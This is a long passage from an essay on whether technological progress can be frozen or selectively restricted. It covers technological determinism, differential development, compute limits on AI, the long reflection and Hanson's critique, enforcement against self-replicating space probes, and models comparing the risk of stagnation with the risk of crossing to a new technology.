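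Norms that depend on a small group can also collapse quickly. Climate scientists mostly avoided publishing on geoengineering until 2006, when the editor of a major journal broke the taboo. Within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Field trials are now going ahead, and E&E News' *UK science academy sees promise in solar geoengineering* reports that a British government agency is putting about £57 million into research. The voluntary agreement on mirror bacteria depends on a similarly small community, and one respected biologist might badly weaken it by changing her mind.

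### Is the course of technology already fixed?

Technological determinists would say these cases are beside the point because no society can hold out against a technology it really needs. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which will reach the bottom whatever barriers people put in its way. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for work there.

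Their main evidence is that inventions tend to arrive as soon as they become possible. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of making aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. After more than 10,000 years apart, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and cities laid out on a grid.

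They also answer the obvious counterexamples. People can do without nuclear power because coal and gas heat a house just as well. Human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, and it has been feasible for only about a generation. They argue that the real test is a technology that has no substitute and offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, such as nuclear weapons, and that restraint fails in those cases. American efforts to control strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years.

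The evidence about simultaneous discovery bears on whether a technology is invented, and much less on whether people adopt it. The Aztecs' neighbours and predecessors put wheels on small clay animals but never built carts, probably because they had no oxen or horses to pull them. A determinist could fairly reply that economic incentives explain this. But people partly determine incentives, and a law that imprisons anyone who buys a cloned baby discourages the purchase as surely as a shortage of oxen discourages building carts.

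The argument is also hard to test. If people give up a technology, the determinist can say that it was not useful enough, or that not enough time has passed. China kept the secret of silk from reaching the West for centuries, although a foreign merchant could have made a fortune from it. On the essay's account, this was only a delay. But a delay that long would greatly help someone who needed time to make superintelligence safe, and Barnett and colleagues accept that delay is possible.

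Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that they had left out agency. Humanity is badly coordinated today, he wrote, but that could change, and a civilisation able to act on its intentions could choose which technologies to develop. He sees a race between people building tools for coordination and people building machines that make human labour worthless.

Kulveit is right that technological determinism holds in a world of rivals but is not a law of nature. Where one authority kept the peace, as in Japan, the pressure to improve weapons largely disappeared. But his reply does not show that coordination will come in time, and his own work on disempowerment describes competitors driving out anyone who holds back, much as Barnett and colleagues would predict. Determinism may well hold for the next ten years but no longer hold in a world with a guardian AI.

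A more practical reply from the Cosmos Institute calls for an AI equivalent of renewable energy, a transformative technology that keeps people in charge. If substitutes make a technology easy to give up, people who want to give one up should invent the substitute. Governments phased out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer much more easily once manufacturers had alternatives for refrigerators.

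### Changing the order

Bostrom proposed a general version of this strategy, differential technological development, in 2002. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. It only requires people to influence which technologies arrive first, not to stop any of them permanently.

The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than how fast they arrive. Suppose that a cheap method of making a lethal virus will arrive in 10 years and a vaccine that works against any such virus will arrive in 15, leaving people unprotected for five years. If a government freezes all research for a decade, the method arrives in year 20 and the vaccine in year 25, so the gap is still five years. If it leaves vaccine research alone and halves the speed of the other work, the method arrives in year 20, five years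 after the vaccine.

This is a serious argument against a general freeze, but it depends on being able to slow one line of research without slowing the other. If the vaccine needs the same experiments as the virus, the government in the example cannot change the order.

Giving up only some technologies also depends on knowing which ones protect people. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, finds that thoughtful people disagree about this, and that each side often thinks the answer is obvious. A missile shield defends a country but also lets it attack without fearing retaliation. Some people expect brain implants to help humans keep up with AI, while others expect companies and governments to use them to control people. Bostrom himself listed superintelligence in 2002 among the technologies worth promoting, partly because it could help with the dangers of nanotechnology.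 Nielsen suspects that few people would now agree, perhaps because Bostrom was wrong, or perhaps because people worry about whichever danger they have heard most about lately.

Bostrom also doubted that anyone could enforce a complete ban on a commercially valuable technology. Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. An imperfectly enforced ban that delays a dangerous invention by eight years may be enough if somebody uses that time to build a defence.

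### Limiting AI alone

The most ambitious proposals for selective restriction now concern AI. Aguirre would ban only systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. People could keep chess programs, which are autonomous and highly intelligent but can only play chess, and protein-design models, which are highly capable in one field but act only on request. They could also have more powerful tools for medicine, science and education.

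This line is easy to cross by accident. A programmer can give an intelligent, general model that only answers questions considerable autonomy by writing a short program that acts on its answers and asks it what to do next. Aguirre therefore also wants hard limits on the amount of computing anyone may use to train or run an AI, with some of the enforcement built into the chips. Only a handful of companies make those chips, so governments would have few manufacturers to inspect. He would also make developers strictly liable for any harm from systems that combine intelligence, generality and autonomy, and give those who build safer tools some protection from lawsuits.

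A fixed limit on computing gets weaker as programmers find more efficient methods. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, then after ten years a developer within the limit can build something that would have taken 1,024 times that much computing at the start. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but it would eventually restrict the computers that hospitals and weather services use. Or they could restrict research into more efficient methods, which would be much closer to Joy's limit on knowledge.

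The AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for the forecast *AI 2027*, accepts that superintelligence will come and wants to delay it until 2040. Axios' *First look* describes the plan, which the group released in July 2026. The United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, and companies in several countries would develop AI gradually instead of racing in secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the plan with five others, wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders can check their work. This openness would make cheating easier to detect, but it would also teach the methods to anyone who wanted to cheat.

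A delay until 2040 requires less of people than a permanent ban, and determinists have less reason to call it impossible. It still has to last fourteen years, during which either country might expect to win by abandoning it. The authors told Axios that they know the politics are difficult but think it is right to recommend what would be good anyway.

AI companies could also set up a rising ceiling among themselves, without a guardian. They would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. They would need a way to measure ability, and one candidate is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, … *p<sub>N</sub>*, its perplexity is

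(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p<sub>N</sub>*)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>.

A model that always gives the right word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it a one-in-five chance has a perplexity of 5. Better models have lower perplexity, so the agreement would forbid models with a perplexity below a set limit.

But perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Two models might predict text equally well even though only one has practised running a laboratory for a week without help. A limit on perplexity would treat them alike, so a company that had reached the limit would have a strong incentive to build the more capable one. If the companies cannot find a measure that tracks danger, they will set the limit either so low that it catches harmless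 models or so high that it misses dangerous ones.

### Would the other sciences slow down too?

Kurzweil quoted, with some discomfort, a passage in which the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski argued that modern technology is a single system. Medicine, for example, depends on chemistry, physics and computing, so Kaczynski concluded that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad. Kurzweil agreed that the benefits and dangers are deeply entangled, but disagreed about which are greater.

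How closely AI is tied to the other sciences depends on the kind of AI. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, changed biology without being general or autonomous. Training the version that did so took less than a thousandth of the computing GPT-4 is thought to have needed. Aguirre's limits would hardly affect research of this kind, but they would affect mathematicians and chemists who give a general model a problem and expect it to work alone for days.

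A limit on new models would leave the existing ones in use, so science would not go backwards. Suppose today's AI lets a cancer laboratory work at twice its pre-AI pace, and unrestricted AI would soon let it work at ten times that pace. Over a decade under the limit, the laboratory would do what once took twenty years, instead of what once took nearly a hundred. It would be making progress faster than ever before, but a patient could still miss a cure that it would have found in time without the limit.

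Forgoing stronger AI models would slow some dangerous research as well as useful research, since a general model that helps a cancer laboratory can also help somebody make a virus. A government could try to keep only the benefits by licensing stronger models to approved hospitals and universities. But a company would have to build those models first, so the policy would restrict who may use a superintelligence, although the aim was to avoid having one.

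## Would a long reflection halt technological change?

Some philosophers propose a long reflection, a period in which humanity, already safe from extinction, works out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps. It might last ten thousand years. Avoiding every irreversible step for that long might require people to give up a good deal of invention.

MacAskill described the long reflection in two podcast interviews in 2018, and *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the main passages. He argues for it because people have often been confident about morality and badly wrong. Aristotle was brilliant and took ethics seriously, yet he defended slavery on the grounds that some people could not live well without it. MacAskill thinks people today probably make equally serious mistakes and don't know which of their beliefs are wrong. Later generations can correct such a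 mistake while everyone still lives on one planet, but it might be impossible to correct once people have carried it to other galaxies.

In his account, people first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero. They then build a society that keeps as many options open as possible, perhaps ending poverty along the way. After that, about 10 billion people spend thousands of years debating what is valuable before humanity commits itself to a particular future.

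The philosopher Toby Ord gives much the same sequence in *The Precipice* (2020). He writes that the aim would be to reach a final answer about which future is best (quoted in *Reading List Preview*, 2022). If reason cannot settle every dispute, people would look for the best compromise between the views that remain.

The EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists proposed lengths ranging from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to the million years that MacAskill suggested in an interview. These lengths seem less strange when compared with the time available. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, 10,000 years is the same fraction of that time as seven hours is of an eighty-year life.

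### What would have to wait?

The 2019 research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, by Hilary Greaves and colleagues, and MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) also describe the proposal. Ord explained his version further in 2026, in comments on researcher Wei Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction*.

| Version | Length | What waits | What goes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's interviews, 2018 | 10,000 years in one, perhaps a million in the other | Moving to the stars; building civilisation in one particular way; telling AIs to work out what is right and do it | Science, greater intelligence and empathy, AIs that contribute moral arguments |
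| Greaves and colleagues, 2019 | Perhaps tens of thousands of years | Irreversible decisions of immense importance, such as spreading to the stars | Perhaps improvements in people's mental abilities |
| Ord, 2020 | Centuries or more | Major irreversible changes, such as settling other stars or redesigning human nature | Everything short of that |
| MacAskill's book, 2022 | Many centuries | Spreading to the stars; any one culture dominating the rest | Migration and experiments with different ways of life |
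| Ord, 2026 | Ideally thousands of years | Superintelligence, settling the galaxy, and other technologies that might cause an existential catastrophe | Science and narrower, safer tools |

Nobody listed in the table proposes a freeze. MacAskill's 2018 version of the long reflection even begins from "a position of far greater technological power than we have now", so people would have to develop much more technology before it could start.

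The versions differ most over superintelligence. In one interview, MacAskill imagined obedient AIs that already run the economy. He thought it would be reckless to tell them to work out what is right and then do it, and wanted them to supply arguments while people made the judgements. Ord wrote in 2026 that he had pictured the reflection coming before superintelligence, and that he thought MacAskill had too, which is hard to reconcile with the interview. Under Ord's version, people would have to enforce a ban on superintelligence for thousands of years, whereas in the interview's version they would have very capable AI and would only have to keep it from making the final decision.

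Greater intelligence raises a similar problem. MacAskill calls higher IQs "strictly good", other things being equal, because they would help people reflect. But a programme that made everybody much cleverer could also change human nature, which Ord wants to leave until after the reflection. People would need a rule for how much enhancement they could allow as preparation for that decision without already making it.

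### Would it take a world government?

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, thinks that avoiding irreversible change is a much bigger job than the philosophers suppose. Small choices by many people often push in the same direction, and within a few decades they can add up to a change that nobody decided to make and nobody could reverse except at enormous cost. A government that wanted to abolish the car now, for example, would have to rebuild most American towns.

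To prevent changes like that for centuries, an authority would have to interfere in ordinary life far more than it would to prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. Hanson thinks it would deserve to be called a "world government". He also expects people would get used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to see it as the proper way to live. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

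Suppose fifty blocs of countries vote once a decade on whether to end the reflection. Each bloc has a veto and a 90 per cent chance of voting to end it. The chance that all fifty agree in any one vote is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5 per cent, so the reflection would last almost 2,000 years on average, even though nearly every bloc wanted to end it. Real blocs would influence each other and might agree sooner. But if Hanson is right about habit, they would become less willing to end the reflection with each generation. A simple majority rule would make the reflection easier to end, with the risk that it could end in the first year.

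Ord replies that Hanson is attacking a straw man. Neither Ord nor MacAskill has suggested banning all new technology until somebody proves it safe or until the reflection is over. They would delay only radical steps, such as superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until people knew that the risk was low, found a safer version, or concluded that the risk was unavoidable. People could adopt some of these technologies during the reflection.

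This answers the charge that the proposal is a general freeze, but it is a weaker answer to the point about small choices, because social media or a new contraceptive could change people's values permanently without looking radical to any regulator. One reply to Hanson was that a reflection could allow many changes that are extremely hard to reverse and forbid only those that nobody could reverse even in principle. Hanson answered that the difference is in how much people would have to sacrifice to reverse a change. If they will accept any sacrifice, he wrote, it isn't clear that anything is irreversible except total extinction.

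He is nearly right, but this helps the defenders more than it helps him. A list that contained only extinction and a few similar things, such as a superintelligence that nobody can switch off, would be short enough to enforce without supervising ordinary life. The drawback is that values would keep drifting throughout, so the people who finally made the decision might have little in common with those who started the reflection.

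Some of Hanson's critics think the underlying disagreement is about values. In *The Age of Em*, he describes a future economy of ems, human minds copied into computers, many of them working nearly all the time. He does not think it would be a bad world. The writer Scott Alexander granted in his review of the book that the em world would have low crime and ample food, but asked whether people might still defend their own "provincial arbitrary values" against it. Someone who doesn't mind what future people come to value has little reason to support a long attempt to get values right.

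Hanson replied that he does have values, and that the em world probably contains more of what he values than today's world does. He would choose an unrestrained age of ems over an endless reflection. One of his critics would accept even an endless reflection if the alternative was AI destroying humanity. They rank the outcomes differently, but this doesn't affect whether anyone could sustain a long reflection without a world government, so that part of Hanson's argument needs a separate answer.

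The critic who would accept an endless reflection also pointed out that most of human history was extremely static by modern standards, so people can evidently live in a world that hardly changes. This fairly answers the worry that people could not bear a long reflection, but it also makes it more likely that they would never bother to end the reflection.

### Is it possible to be safe first and decide later?

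Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that people could remove the great dangers before making the great decisions. According to the EA Forum entry, making humanity safe might require people to set up a global government, enhance their own minds or settle other planets, which are among the decisions they were supposed to postpone.

A guardian AI could provide the safety that a long reflection needs, but its makers would first have to tell it what to protect, who counts as human and which dangers justify force. They would be answering some of the hardest moral questions before the reflection had begun.

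The length of the period makes this problem worse. If the risk of an existential catastrophe stayed at 1 per cent a century, the chance of one during a 10,000-year reflection would be 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent. But Ord shows in *The Precipice* that if the risk starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth each century, humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving every century to come. People would need institutions strong enough to keep lowering the risk every century, which might be very hard to abolish later.

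Ord accepts that it is a simplification to say people would eliminate every trap and then start to reflect. But he thinks the order is roughly right, and that people should deal with the current emergencies and build good defences before they reflect. He expects most later traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. He is also wary of giving the reflection a formal structure, because a bad structure could itself be a trap.

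Dai thinks humanity may become secure only when the long reflection is mostly finished, rather than before it begins. Even if humanity had dealt with every outside danger, its own flaws could send the reflection irreversibly in the wrong direction, or people could become overconfident and end it too early. If he is right, the safeguards would have to work throughout the reflection, while the people running them were still learning.

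Provisional decisions are the best answer to Stocker. People commit to much less if they can amend a guardian's duties than if those duties are permanent. But the protection is then only as reliable as the amendment procedure, because a majority that had reasoned badly could vote to remove the protection.

### Can people improve their values while standing still?

Stocker also suspects that people need to do moral philosophy in the middle of real life. This is part of a larger argument that limiting material progress would also weaken moral progress.

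In the past, people often suffered for some kinds of bad thinking. A tribe with mistaken ideas about animals went hungry, an army with a foolish theory of war lost, and a firm that misjudged its customers went bankrupt. Engineers learn to follow a chain of reasoning and to drop an idea that fails, and a society that respects engineers may reason better about other subjects too. If a long reflection removed war, growth and expansion, people would lose many of these tests. Beliefs that are enjoyable or make the believer look good would then have an advantage over true ones.

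In a static economy, unlike a growing one, people can become richer only at someone else's expense. This also gives them a stronger reason to use moral arguments to serve their own interests. For example, a region that wanted a larger share of the food might pay philosophers to argue that it deserved one.

A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* argued that people who reason for too long without checking their ideas against the world will probably reach wrong conclusions, because any step of a long argument can be wrong. If each step is 99 per cent reliable, an argument of a hundred steps has about a 37 per cent chance of containing no mistake. The commenter would let people expand into space and reflect at the same time.

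These are good arguments against a freeze, but they apply much less to the proposals in the table. A ban on settling other stars would still let businesses fail and engineers build bridges that might collapse. However, an economy confined to one solar system would eventually have to stop growing in physical terms, possibly well before a 10,000-year reflection ended.

*What We Owe the Future* proposes migration as another test of ideas. If societies try different ways of living and people can move between them fairly freely, a society that attracts many newcomers is probably doing something right. MacAskill also wants to stop any one culture from becoming powerful enough to conquer the others, perhaps with international rules against very populous countries. These suggestions conflict, because a country that attracted enough people would reach the population limit and have to close its borders,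 and the test would stop working just when it had produced a clear result. The test can also mislead, because a society could be pleasant to live in only because it lived off its neighbours.

Some moral progress may depend on new technology. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that people find it easier to behave well when they have to give up less to do so. For example, a nobleman in 1526 would have found slaves valuable, but a rich household in 2026 has no use for them. The commenter thinks people have improved their circumstances more than their characters. If the commenter is right, a reflection that held back cheap substitutes for meat would make it harder for people to see what is wrong with factory farms.

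### More time, better people or better machines?

Dai (2026) proposes a "Long Self-Correction" because he thinks the word "reflection" wrongly implies that humans only need more time to think. He considers humans too flawed at present to build or oversee powerful AI, or even to serve as the model for its values. In his view, they are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy and do not realise how bad they are. They are also easy to manipulate, and they care a great deal about power and status but rarely mention either when they plan the future. He picked out flaws that he thinks would be hard to fix even with help from AI or higher intelligence.

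He hopes that people have somehow made progress on these flaws over a very long time, and might continue if nobody gains the power to derail the process permanently. He therefore has reason to preserve the conditions in which that progress happened. He does not claim to know what those conditions were, but they included printing, trade and many inventions, so a general freeze might remove something essential. He does want to keep people from building superintelligence until they have made much more progress on these flaws.

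Ord sees little conflict between this and his own proposal, and regards Dai's list as a useful account of what people would have to fix during a long reflection. He is more optimistic, because people made so much moral progress over the past three thousand years even though few had the freedom to think about moral questions. Ord would include scientific research in the long reflection, since people need to know what is physically possible before they can choose well.

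A commenter in the same discussion asked at what level of technology the world would be comfortable stopping. Perhaps the AI of 2031, used well for long enough, would cure cancer and bring everyone to an American middle-class income. Supporters of a pause could then promise people those benefits while asking them to do without stronger AI. They would have to show that the promise was realistic, but it is a far more attractive offer than a halt to all technological change.

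MacAskill now prefers the broader idea of a viatopia, and presents the long reflection as one possible example. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines a viatopia as an intermediate state of society that is on track for a future close to the best possible, whatever that turns out to be. People might agree on what puts a society in a good position before they agree on where it should go, just as a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants can still see that a good education will help.

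MacAskill's provisional list of things that would help any society includes scientific knowledge and technological capability, along with material abundance and a very low risk of catastrophe. A permanent freeze would fail by this standard, because a society that gave up new technology would also give up some of the futures it might later want. But MacAskill also asks whether people should speed up AI to cure disease or slow it down to gain wisdom and security, and the definition of viatopia is too general to settle that question. The concept also concerns the world after superintelligence, so it gives little guidance to someone who thinks, as Dai does, that people should not build superintelligence yet.

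*For A Deep Reflection* takes the opposite approach to Dai's and proposes using AI to help with the thinking. The essay accepts that nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years while people reflected. But once AI can do most intellectual work, it might achieve more in a few years than people could in a thousand. A reflection that short would require hardly any restraint, apart from a rule against transforming the universe in the meantime.

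Using AI to speed up the reflection would solve Hanson's problem of a period that never ends, and would ease most of the worry about stagnation. But people would have to trust the AI's moral arguments, and Dai lists being swayed by plausible-sounding philosophy as a human flaw. An AI with slightly wrong values could convince people within three years of a mistake they might have noticed if they had reflected for three hundred.

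### The probes

Suppose that, fifty years into a long reflection, three hundred wealthy enthusiasts decide they have waited long enough. They have designed a car-sized probe that would fly to a nearby star, mine an asteroid there and build two copies of itself, which would fly on and do the same. If each round took a century, there would be about a million probes after 2,000 years. The probes would be programmed to prepare every planet they find for human settlers.

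The launch is as close to irreversible as anything short of extinction. If the first probe travels at 90 per cent of the speed of light and the authorities send a second after it ten years later at 99 per cent, the second needs a century to catch up, 99 light years from Earth. In practice the chase would fail much sooner, because a probe bound for a star five light years away would arrive, and could start copying itself, before the second probe had left.

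It is unclear who has the right to stop the launch. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that private actors should not transform the universe by accident, but does not say who should prevent them. Ord prefers a process without much formal structure, so nobody in particular would be in charge. The enthusiasts could also reply that they never agreed to wait. *Reading List Preview* asks who Ord means when he writes that "we" will reflect. Ord compares the long reflection to the Renaissance, in which most people took no part, and *Reading List Preview* raises the concern that those who enjoy long moral discussions may decide for everyone else.

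The country with the launch site could refuse permission, but the enthusiasts might find another country that would allow the launch. A government that controlled nearly all launches could stop the three hundred enthusiasts easily. A podcast episode announced in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026) discusses why SpaceX could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying, and whether the country could then lock its rivals out of space. But nobody could stop such a government from launching its own probes, and its rivals might attack the launch sites to keep it from trying. A treaty requiring many states to approve any interstellar launch would be fairer. Neyman's night watchman, which would block early claims to space, could enforce it.

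How far the enforcer's powers reach depends on how hard it is to launch a probe.

- **A probe needs a large rocket from Earth.** Inspectors license launches and look inside the cargo. Ordinary research goes on as before, and even the enthusiasts may continue to design probes.
- **Factories on the Moon or the asteroids can build probes.** Inspectors have to visit those factories and track what leaves them. Space industry becomes a heavily regulated business, as nuclear power is now, but a biologist or a software company on Earth notices nothing.
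- **A small workshop can build and launch one.** The enforcer has to watch workshops, or restrict the designs for self-copying machines and very fast engines. Researchers who want such machines for ordinary mining or for deflecting comets then lose their freedom too.

In the first two cases, the long reflection delays irreversible steps and leaves most technology alone. In the third, Hanson's world government looks hard to avoid. A reflection that begins in the first case could reach the third after a few centuries of ordinary engineering, so its supervisors might have to slow some of that engineering long before any workshop could launch a probe.

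The supervisors could make their task easier by giving people less reason to cheat. They might permit probes that only take measurements and cannot copy themselves, since these would bring back knowledge that the reflection needs. They could also promise every group a share of space when the reflection ends. MacAskill has suggested that 10 billion people might each receive something like a thousand galaxies and then trade. The enthusiasts might accept this if they expected to live long enough to use their share.

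Some people would still try, and over such a long period even rare failures matter. Suppose a thousand groups could launch a probe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance every year of getting one past the inspectors. Over 10,000 years the expected number of escapes is ten, so at least one is almost certain. To hold the chance of any escape to about 1 per cent, the inspectors would have to reduce each group's yearly chance to one in a billion, which would probably require much more intrusive surveillance. If AI shortened the reflection to five years, the original inspections would leave a risk of only about 0.5 per cent. But that would require building the kind of AI that Ord wanted to postpone until after the reflection.

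## What would a freeze cost, and would it keep people safe?

A permanent freeze would rule out most futures before anyone had compared them, unlike a long reflection, which would end with a choice about the future. Bostrom counts such a freeze as an existential catastrophe even if everyone lives comfortably. Whether he is right depends partly on one's values and partly on whether people in a frozen world would survive.

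### Is standing still a catastrophe?

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes by how far humanity gets towards "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable.

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching maturity | An engineered virus kills everyone in 2090 |
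| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | People farm contentedly for ever with the tools of 2026 |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismal and beyond repair | Machines fill the galaxy, but none of them feels anything |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then ruins them | A flourishing civilisation among the stars destroys itself |

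This classification depends on a value judgement, roughly that a future is better the more good lives it contains. Bostrom estimates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and always supports a billion people, about 10<sup>16</sup> people could live normal lives on it. At a hundred years each, they would live 10<sup>18</sup> years in total. People who spread to other stars could live at least 10<sup>34</sup>. Counted in years of life, a frozen Earth would therefore achieve only about one part in ten quadrillion of what was possible.

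But it is also ten quadrillion more lives than extinction would allow, and Bostrom's case for preventing extinction uses that smaller number. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström recalls Bostrom's claim that lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. A millionth of a percentage point is 10<sup>−8</sup>, and 10<sup>−8</sup> × 10<sup>16</sup> lives is a hundred million lives. If such a small reduction in risk matters so much, a freeze that really kept humanity alive for a billion years would be an enormous achievement, even though Bostrom's scheme lists it beside extinction.

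Other people would deny that such a world has suffered a catastrophe. Its inhabitants fall in love, raise children and play music, and their descendants do the same for a billion years. The people who might have lived around other stars never exist, so nobody has deprived them of anything. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody. Someone could also reach this conclusion by valuing humanity in its present form, as one might value an old forest, and not wanting to exchange it for a larger amount of something else.

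This defence works best for a freeze that each generation could lift but chooses to keep. An irreversible freeze would be a real loss, though a far smaller one than extinction.

### Risk that adds up and risk taken once

Even someone content with a frozen world needs it to last. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* distinguishes state risk from transition risk, a distinction that Bostrom introduced and Ord renamed. State risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a certain condition, such as having thousands of nuclear missiles on alert. Transition risk is the one-time risk of moving to a new technology, such as switching on the first superintelligence.

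A freeze avoids transition risk but leaves people exposed to state risk. If the state risk is *s* a year, the chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *s*)<sup>*t*</sup>. If people instead take a single risk *c* and then face a lower yearly risk *s′*, the chance is (1 − *c*)(1 − *s′*)<sup>*t*</sup>. The table compares a freeze with a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year to a transition with an initial risk of 10 per cent and a state risk of 0.01 per cent a year afterwards.

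| Years | Chance of survival if frozen | Chance of survival after crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 90% |
| 117 | 89% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 81% |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% | 33% |

The freeze is safer than crossing for about the first 117 years, after which crossing is safer. So a sixty-year-old who cares only about her own lifetime would prefer the freeze, while someone who cares about her great-great-great-grandchildren might not.

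These figures are only illustrative, but 0.1 per cent a year is not unreasonably high. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six, or about 0.18 per cent a year. However, he attributed more than half of that to AI, and a freeze would avoid most of the AI risk if it began early enough.

A guardian could reverse the result. If it removed 99 per cent of the yearly risk in the frozen world, people there would have a 99 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years. If crossing still left people with a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent, their chance of survival would always be lower than in the frozen world, which would be safer both at the start and in every later year.

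But a guardian able to protect a frozen world could presumably protect a changing one too. If it cuts the yearly risk a hundredfold in both worlds, crossing becomes the safer choice after about 11,700 years instead of 117. If it also cuts the risk of crossing a hundredfold, to 0.1 per cent, the figure drops back to about 111 years. So the guardian changes the answer only if it is much better at protecting a frozen world than at getting people safely through a new invention. That again depends on how well it judges unfamiliar technology.

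The example also favours crossing by including only one dangerous transition. If people took a new 0.1 per cent risk every year for ever, they would be no safer than in the frozen world. Crossing makes people safer only if dangerous transitions eventually become rarer or less risky.

Natural disasters limit how safe a freeze could be if nothing protected people from them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. Over a thousand years, that adds up to at most about 0.1 per cent. At that rate, natural risk would take about 92,000 years to reach the 10 per cent risk that people took by crossing. A guardian that deflected asteroids could lengthen that time.

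So nearly all the yearly risk in the table would have to come from things people have made. A society that already had engineered viruses could still wipe out humanity after it stopped inventing, while a tribe that stopped at stone axes would be unlikely to.

### Stopping halfway up a cliff

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* compares humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff without a rope. A climber who stays still will tire and fall, so the way to safety is to reach the top. MacAskill argues that stagnating at a dangerous level of technology would likewise be unsustainable. For example, a world that had stopped inventing in the 1920s would have depended on fossil fuels, with few good substitutes when they ran out or overheated the planet.

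A freeze on human technology would also not stop bacteria from evolving resistance to existing antibiotics, and it would prevent doctors from developing new ones. After a century, surgeons with the same equipment might lose far more patients to infection. A guardian could protect people by supplying new antibiotics and catching anyone who made a virus. MacAskill's argument is therefore strong against a freeze that people attempt alone, but weaker if a competent guardian is involved.

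Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a mathematical version of the argument. In their first model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology, which keeps rising unless it is frozen. If *X* is the yearly risk added up over all future time, the chance of never having a catastrophe is *e*<sup>−*X*</sup>. A freeze fixes the yearly risk at some level above zero, so *X* is infinite and that chance is zero. Growth might also end in catastrophe, but it allows people to reach a level of technology at which the yearly risk falls towards zero.

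They then ask what happens if people move along the same path faster. Say that humanity has to get through a stage of technology that carries a risk of 0.1 per cent a year. The chance of surviving it is 82 per cent if it takes 200 years and 90 per cent if it takes 100. Faster growth may make the next few years more dangerous, but it shortens the time people spend in danger. They contrast this with a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower then than now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

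This model gives no reason to expect that advanced technology will ever be safe. The second model adds one, that richer people will give up more consumption for safety. Technology at level *A* allows consumption of up to *A*, but society can choose to consume only a fraction *x* of that, so consumption is *Ax*. The yearly risk is proportional to *A*<sup>α</sup>*x*<sup>β</sup>, where β is larger than α.

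When α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology and using all of it doubles both consumption and risk. If society halves *x* when technology doubles, consumption stays the same and risk falls by half. A poor society will probably choose the extra consumption, because food and heating matter a great deal to it. A rich one gains less from another car and has more to lose, so it will eventually prefer safety. Risk therefore rises at first and later falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

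Aschenbrenner concludes in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky". The model counts against a freeze but gives some support to selective restriction, because people in the example become safer by inventing more and adopting less of what they invent. Choosing a lower *x* can mean banning risky production processes or spending more on detecting pandemics.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that β exceeds α, which guarantees that a society can always keep its present consumption and use better technology to become safer. That assumption is reasonable for factories and pollution, but much less obvious for a technology that someone can misuse at home, because the rest of society can give up consumption without stopping them.

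The result about speed also depends on all technology accelerating together. The two economists give their own counterexample, in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while everything else speeds up. In that case, acceleration can reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero.

The models described so far contain only state risk. If each new invention is instead a dangerous experiment, a freeze can lower the total risk by avoiding later experiments, while doing the same experiments sooner leaves the total unchanged. A later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) concludes that the safest growth rate is "typically positive" and may be high. A passage of that version that appears in *Strategy* (2026) adds that hurrying may make the experiments more dangerous, which limits how high the safest rate can be. But that rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

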